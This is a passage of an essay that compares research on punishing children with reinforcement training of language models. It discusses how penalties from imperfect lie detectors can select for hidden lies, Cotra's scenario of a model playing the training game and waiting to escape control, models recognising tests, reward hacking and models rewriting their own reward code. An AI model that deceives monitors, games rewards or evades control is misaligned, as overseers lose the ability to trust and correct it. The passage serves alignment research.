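Developers are also starting to use detectors of a model's internal activity. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that OpenAI is adding them to its monitoring of reasoning and tool use. A detector that only alerts staff creates no pressure on the model to evade it, but it does create that pressure if its results influence the model's rewards. For developers who use a detector in training, Cundy and Gleave recommend a true positive rate above 90 per cent and a second monitor, kept out of training, to check whether the model has adapted to the detector.

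## Whether findings about children apply to machine training

In 1950, Alan Turing suggested building a simple "child machine" and educating it, instead of programming an adult mind. As Drechsler and Plump recall in *Formal Raising* (2026), he thought reward and punishment would be only part of this education, and that the teacher might not fully understand what was happening inside the pupil.

*The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem* (2026) compares the training that gives a model its values to a child's upbringing in family and society. It recommends parenting based on love, reason and respect, and suggests that people negotiate with a model about its goals. This advice rests on the large assumption that whatever makes gentle parenting work in children also exists in models.

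An argument about penalties can start from less:

1. Overseers penalise misconduct only when they detect it.
2. The learner has ways to misbehave that overseers are unlikely to detect.
3. Rewards and penalties move the learner towards whatever has paid better.
4. So penalties may lead the learner to hide its misconduct instead of giving it up.

Nothing in this argument is specific to children, so it applies to any learner for which its premises are true. Evidence about children matters for more specific claims, such as the claim that explanations help or that a threat spoils an appeal to conscience. To apply those claims to models, we have to assume that whatever causes these effects in children is also present in models.

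### The same incentive

Suppose a learner gains 1 point from misconduct and loses 2 points if caught. Suppose also that overseers catch 90% of open misconduct and 10% of hidden misconduct.

| Conduct | Chance of detection | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty | none | 0 |
| Open misconduct | 90% | 1 − 0.9 × 2 = −0.8 |
| Hidden misconduct | 10% | 1 − 0.1 × 2 = +0.8 |

Hidden misconduct earns the highest average reward, whether the learner is a child or a language model. Catching more open misconduct doesn't change this. If overseers caught open misconduct 99 per cent of the time, its average reward would fall to −0.98, but hidden misconduct would still earn 0.8. Overseers would have to catch more than half of hidden misconduct to make it less rewarding than honesty.

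The learner must also be able to hide misbehavior. Most three-year-olds can't keep up a lie about a toy, so a mother who asks a follow-up question will often get the truth. A model's misconduct can be hidden without the model intending it, because the detector misses it.

Overseers also penalise good conduct by mistake. Teachers at the harsher West African school beat children for forgetting a pencil, and lie detectors flag some honest answers as lies. Such mistakes make honesty less rewarding, so hiding becomes more attractive.

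### An update is not a choice

Children and models differ most in how penalties change what they do. A child who remembers a scolding may think about it before he reaches for the tin. A model in training doesn't have to think about the penalty at all, because the training program changes the policy itself after each answer or batch of answers. The simplest version of this method, called a policy gradient, uses the rule

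θ ← θ + α (R − b) ∇ log π(y | x)

- x is the question, and y is the answer that the model gave.
- θ stands for the model's adjustable settings, of which a large model has many billions. The arrow means that the program replaces the old settings with the new ones.
- π(y | x) is the policy, meaning the probability that the model answers x with y.
- ∇ log π(y | x) is the gradient of the logarithm of that probability. It is the direction in which a small change to the settings would make the answer more probable fastest.
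- R is the reward for the answer.
- b is the baseline, usually an average of the rewards for similar answers.
- α is the step size, a small number that limits how far one answer can move the settings.

The program makes an answer more probable if it earns more than the baseline, so that R − b is positive, and less probable if it earns less. An answer that beats the baseline by twice as much has twice the effect.

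Suppose a model misbehaves openly half the time and is honest the other half. Its average reward, which serves as the baseline, is −0.4. Honesty earns 0, which is 0.4 above the baseline, so it becomes more common. Once open misconduct has disappeared, the baseline is also 0, and honest answers no longer affect the model's settings. If the model then tries hidden misconduct, that earns on average 0.8 more than the baseline. The model therefore stays honest only until it comes across something that earns a higher reward.

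### Training can reinforce only what the model tries

The y in the rule is an answer the model produced, so the program can't directly reinforce a lie the model has never produced. Children can also learn by thinking up a new excuse, hearing one from a sibling, or watching a classmate get beaten for a bad one.

How often the model tries hidden misconduct therefore matters a great deal. If it does so once in a million episodes (an episode is one attempt at a task), there is a 99 per cent chance that it won't do so in 10,000 episodes. If it does so once in a hundred episodes, there will be about 100 cases in 10,000 episodes, and about 90 of them will escape detection and earn the full reward.

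A simplified calculation shows how much the initial rarity of hidden misconduct matters. Suppose the model has already given up open misconduct, a single setting controls how often it chooses hidden misconduct over honesty, and the step size is 0.1. Let h be the probability of hidden misconduct. On average, each episode raises the logarithm of the odds of hidden misconduct by 0.1 × 0.8 × h(1 − h), so the increase is small while h is small. If h starts at one in a hundred, it reaches one half after about 1,350 episodes. If it starts at one in a million, it takes about 12.5 million episodes. Rarity is therefore poor protection against hidden misconduct in a very long training run, though it works well in a short one.

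Cundy and Gleave saw a large rise in lying with GRPO but not with DPO. This is probably because a model has to try a lie before GRPO can reinforce it, while DPO trains only on fixed pairs of answers and gives the model no chance to try new ones.

However, penalties can make hidden misconduct more common before anything has rewarded it, because when open misconduct becomes less probable, something else has to become more probable. Suppose that a model starts with 90 per cent open misconduct, 9.9 per cent honesty and 0.1 per cent hidden misconduct. If training removes the open kind and the other two keep their proportions, hidden misconduct rises tenfold to 1 per cent, which is common enough to turn up quickly in training. The model's settings also affect many answers, so reinforcing one deceptive answer may make similar ones more probable even if the model has never given them.

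The size of the penalty may also have less effect on a model than on a child. GRPO, in its standard form, rates each answer by how far its reward is from the group's average, divided by the spread of rewards in the group. If seven answers are honest and score 0, one detected lie has the same effect on the model's settings whether it scores −1 or −100, whereas a child would notice the difference. The penalty's size does make a difference when the group also includes undetected lies, because it changes how honest answers, detected lies and undetected lies compare.

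### Fear, resentment, affection and fairness

Much of the research on discipline concerns feelings, but a low reward changes a model's parameters in the same way whether or not the model has feelings.

The essay *two notions of a goal* points out that a model with a training cut-off stops learning once it is in use, whereas people keep learning as they act. A child's fear of punishment may fade, as it perhaps did in the boys whom Jonathan Freedman threatened severely. A boy who touches a forbidden toy 20 times without hearing the buzzer learns that it's safe, but a released model that tells 20 lies without a penalty doesn't change. This should make both honesty and evasive habits more durable in models than in children, at least until the next round of training.

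Martin Hoffman thought that a parent who relies on power makes a child angry at the parent, which distracts the child from what he did. Resentment has no obvious place in the update rule for training a model, because R − b (the reward minus a baseline) doesn't depend on what the model thinks of its overseers. But language models first learn from human writing, which is full of stories in which mistreated people and machines rebel. A model might reproduce that pattern if its training resembled mistreatment in a story, though this is speculation.

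Findings about affection are even harder to apply to machine training. Grazyna Kochanska found that toddlers who enjoyed their mothers' company behaved better later, and younger children in Victoria Talwar's experiment often told the truth to please the experimenter. A model usually begins each training episode without any record of the earlier ones, so it has little chance to form a relationship with anyone. Training does reward answers that please the people who score them, but a model can please them with flattery as well as honesty.

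In Joan Grusec and Jacqueline Goodnow's account, a child who understands a rule may still reject it as unfair. Before most of their harmful answers, Khursheed and colleagues' models reasoned that the rules didn't apply, which seems similar. But the training had rewarded those answers and probably reinforced the reasoning before them, whereas a child doesn't usually need a reward to feel that a rule is unfair.

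Findings that depend on the incentive to avoid detection are therefore more likely to apply to models than findings that depend on how children feel about their parents. (Models could still resemble children in the second respect, having learned from what people write, but only experiments on models can show it.)

### More control than any parent has

Developers can record everything a model writes in training and, unlike parents, can go back to an earlier version and train it again differently. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope emphasised this difference in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*, which Byrnes (2023) quotes and criticises in *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*. They argued that parents must work on a child's brain from outside, with only crude tools such as rewards, punishments and a good example. Children sometimes do the opposite of what their parents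 want just to be rebellious. Developers can instead calculate how to change each of a model's settings to make a given behaviour more likely.

Training a model is far more precise than punishing a child, but that precision can do harm when the measurement is bad. When a detector misses a lie, the reward is high, and the program calculates exactly how to make that lie more likely. This is how Cundy and Gleave's weaker detectors turned a mostly honest model into one that nearly always lied. With accurate detectors, the same precision favoured honesty. Kutasov and colleagues trained a Claude model with reasons, which also changed its conduct faster and further than any parenting programme has changed a child's.

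Belrose and Pope also argued that training would tend to remove a secret plan to harm people, because the parts of the model that held the plan could do something more useful. This may be true of a plan that worsens the model's performance. But if the model gives the same answers with or without the plan, R − b is also the same, and the rewards put no direct pressure on the plan. If the plan involves lies that earn extra reward, training will strengthen it.

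Steven Byrnes disagrees with them about children, though he treats this as a minor point. He thinks children grow up to be decent mostly because of innate drives, and that parenting deserves about as much credit for this as for their four-chambered hearts. If so, parents' discipline is a poor guide to producing honesty in a system that lacks those drives. The weak links between discipline and lying fit this view, although they could also be weak because both are hard to measure. Byrnes adds that training a model on people's ratings approximates adults' preferences rather than children's innate drives.

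He is more worried that competition and poor coordination could lead to disaster even if AI were technically easy to control, and that developers may train future systems quite differently from today's language models. Such systems might keep learning while they work, as people do, and a person can keep a secret wish for years without his brain erasing it. Researchers also couldn't repeat a test on the same system if every experience changed it. Belrose replied that the argument applies to any system whose internal workings developers can directly optimise, not just to today's kind of language model.

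Being able to restart training has been a clear advantage so far, at least for research. Talwar and Kang Lee had to compare two schools that differed in many ways, whereas Cundy and Gleave could choose a starting model that seldom lied, train copies of it, and change only the detector. The advantage is more limited outside the laboratory. *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”* objects that developers can't retrain a model if its failure has killed them.

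A developer also cannot tell from a complete record of a model's answers alone which of them are lies. Drechsler and Plump hope to rely less on penalties by having a separate program check possible actions against explicit, ranked rules. In one of their examples, an attacker asks where somebody is. Protecting life ranks above truthfulness, so the program chooses a false answer but still records it as a breach of truthfulness. They point out that training can make bad conduct rare without ruling it out, whereas a strict rule can exclude it whenever there is an acceptable alternative. But their method still depends on recognising misconduct, because the program starts from a description of each action, such as whether it manipulates the user. Drechsler and Plump accept that the check can approve the wrong action if that description is wrong.

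### Does correction teach a model to please its overseers?

The best-known argument that punishing a model teaches it to hide misbehaviour is Cotra (2022), *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover*. She imagined a company that trains a model called Alex to do all kinds of computer work by rewarding whatever human judges approve of. She assumed that the company races to build the most powerful model it can, that the method works well enough to automate scientific research, and that the company takes only basic safety measures. When its staff find bad behaviour, they penalise it, train Alex further and test again.

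In Cotra's scenario, Alex comes to understand that it is in training and what its judges are likely to notice. She compared this with a dog that has worked out when it can safely steal food, and with a schoolchild who has some idea of how the teacher marks, though Alex would know far more than either. She expected Alex to "play the training game", which means doing whatever looks best to its judges. Often this would mean behaving well, but judges make mistakes, and sometimes a lie would score higher. For example, if the Catholic Church had trained Alex in the 1400s, Alex would have scored higher by not saying that the earth goes round the sun.

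On this argument, honesty can at best earn as much reward as playing the game, and only if training never rewards deceit. Penalising the faults that people find would change which faults are rewarded. If the company caught Alex trying to escape its control and penalised the attempt, Alex's best strategy would be to wait until it could make an attempt that nobody could punish afterwards. Cotra concluded that such penalties would select for patience, as a mother's scolding may teach a boy to wait until she is in the garden before he misbehaves.

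Later experiments support her claim about incentives. Penalties for detected lies and penalties for visible signs of cheating have each led to misconduct that was harder to see. Some recent Claude models can often identify tests when asked, an ability Alex would need. However, the models in Cundy and Gleave's experiment became evasive without needing to understand their training or plan anything. This result shows that the incentive can work on a fairly simple learner, but it isn't evidence that a more capable one would try to seize power.

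The same experiment also gives some evidence against the stronger version of her argument. Cotra said she would change her mind if researchers repeatedly and correctly predicted that a model would fail to use an ability that its training rewarded. Her example was a model that can recognise red and is rewarded for approaching red objects, but goes to purple ones instead. When the lie detector was accurate, models became mostly honest, even though an undetected lie still earned more reward than the truth and other runs had shown that such models could learn to evade a detector. But the scores used in training came from a separate model that had seen few undetected lies. Those scores may therefore have favoured honesty, in which case the models were not passing up any available reward.

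Cotra thought that experiments on the models of 2022 couldn't settle much, because those models lacked the creativity and self-knowledge to work out what their trainers would reward and act accordingly. She compared such experiments to aliens studying mice to find out whether human visitors would be dangerous. She also thought the evidence could stay ambiguous as models improved. If researchers penalise faults and then find fewer of them, the model may have stopped misbehaving or may have learned to anticipate the tests, just as a punished child who seems to behave better may have stopped misbehaving or may be hiding it.

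### Does a penalised model want to avoid penalties?

A child who lies to escape a scolding wants to avoid the scolding, but Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argued that we shouldn't assume a trained model has a similar motive. He defined a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably prefers getting the reward without completing the task to completing the task without the reward. A reward optimizer trained to eat pizza, for example, would choose the reward over the pizza. He limited his argument to policy-gradient methods such as the one above.

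In that rule, R is a number that the training program uses to change the model's settings. Training can work without the model having any information about R or any goal of increasing it. The game-playing program that was rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right instead. Similarly, a model that tells lies a detector misses may have no goal of evading the detector, because training may only have given it a habit of telling that kind of lie.

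Others disagree about how far this extends. *when is reward ever the optimization target* notes that the writer Gwern regards reward as the target for a broad range of reinforcement-learning algorithms. For example, an algorithm that predicts the reward from each possible plan and chooses the plan with the highest prediction is optimizing for reward.

Training can produce hidden misconduct whether a model learns a habit or learns to seek reward, but the two kinds of model should respond differently to a new detector. If a model has only a habit, telling it about the detector should make little difference to its lies, and many of them may get caught, whereas a model that seeks reward should adjust. Similarly, a pupil who has learned to say "I don't know" to every question is easier to catch than one who works out what the teacher can check.

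One reason to doubt that models would seek reward has weakened. An agent that learns everything by trial and error can't value reward until it has some idea of it, and by then it may have acquired other aims. But a language model is trained on text about reward, and about machines that pursue it, before reinforcement learning begins. Turner has acknowledged this and now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect it to arise spontaneously.

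The direct evidence is limited. Anthropic trained models on tasks that they could cheat at, then gave them a chance to rewrite the code that set their own reward. The models did so in well under 1 per cent of about 33,000 trials, as one would expect if Turner is right. Ordinary reward hacking, such as gaming a program's tests, is far more common, but it fits both views because it earns reward whether or not the model is pursuing reward. To tell the two views apart, researchers have to change what a model believes about its rewards and see whether its behaviour changes too, as Højmark and colleagues did.

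### Predictions about models

The table restates the main findings about children as predictions about models. "Partly" means experiments tested something close to the prediction or gave mixed results, and "no" means none of the model experiments described earlier tested it.

| Finding about children | Prediction about models | Condition it needs | Tested? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pupils at the harsher West African school lied more, and more skilfully | Penalties for detected lies lead to lies that the detector misses | The model tries such lies, and the detector misses enough of them | Yes: Cundy and Gleave found this with weaker detectors, but mostly honest models with accurate ones |
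| A threat of trouble cancelled the effect of an appeal to conscience | Telling a model about penalties weakens an instruction to be honest | The model responds to threats much as people do in the texts it learned from | No |
| Teenagers told their parents less after angry reactions | A model admits fewer faults if admitting them costs it reward | Training rewards or penalises the admissions | Partly: OpenAI's separately rewarded confessions missed little misbehaviour |
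| Boys who obeyed a mild threat were more likely to leave the robot alone weeks later | A small penalty has a more lasting effect than a large one | The model draws conclusions about itself from its own conduct | No |
| Early punishment kept boys and puppies from temptation better than late punishment | Penalising the step where misconduct begins works better than scoring the whole episode | The training program can score each step separately | No |
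| Boys who heard a reason touched forbidden toys less | Training that includes reasons carries over better to new situations | The reasons fit the rules, and later training doesn't reward breaking them | Partly: reasons helped in Anthropic's tests, but made little difference once training rewarded rule-breaking |
| Toddlers' obedience under prompting didn't predict good behaviour alone | Good conduct in obvious tests is a poor guide to conduct elsewhere | The model can tell tests from ordinary use | Partly: models recognise some tests, and Claude 4's good conduct in conversation carried over poorly to work with tools |
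| Toddlers who enjoyed their mothers' company behaved better later | Friendly treatment in training makes a model more honest | The model has something like an attachment that lasts from one episode to the next | No |
| Corporal punishment had no lasting benefit on average | Larger penalties don't make a model more honest | Overseers catch too little hidden misconduct for the larger penalty to outweigh the gain | No: Cundy and Gleave varied the detector but kept the penalty the same |
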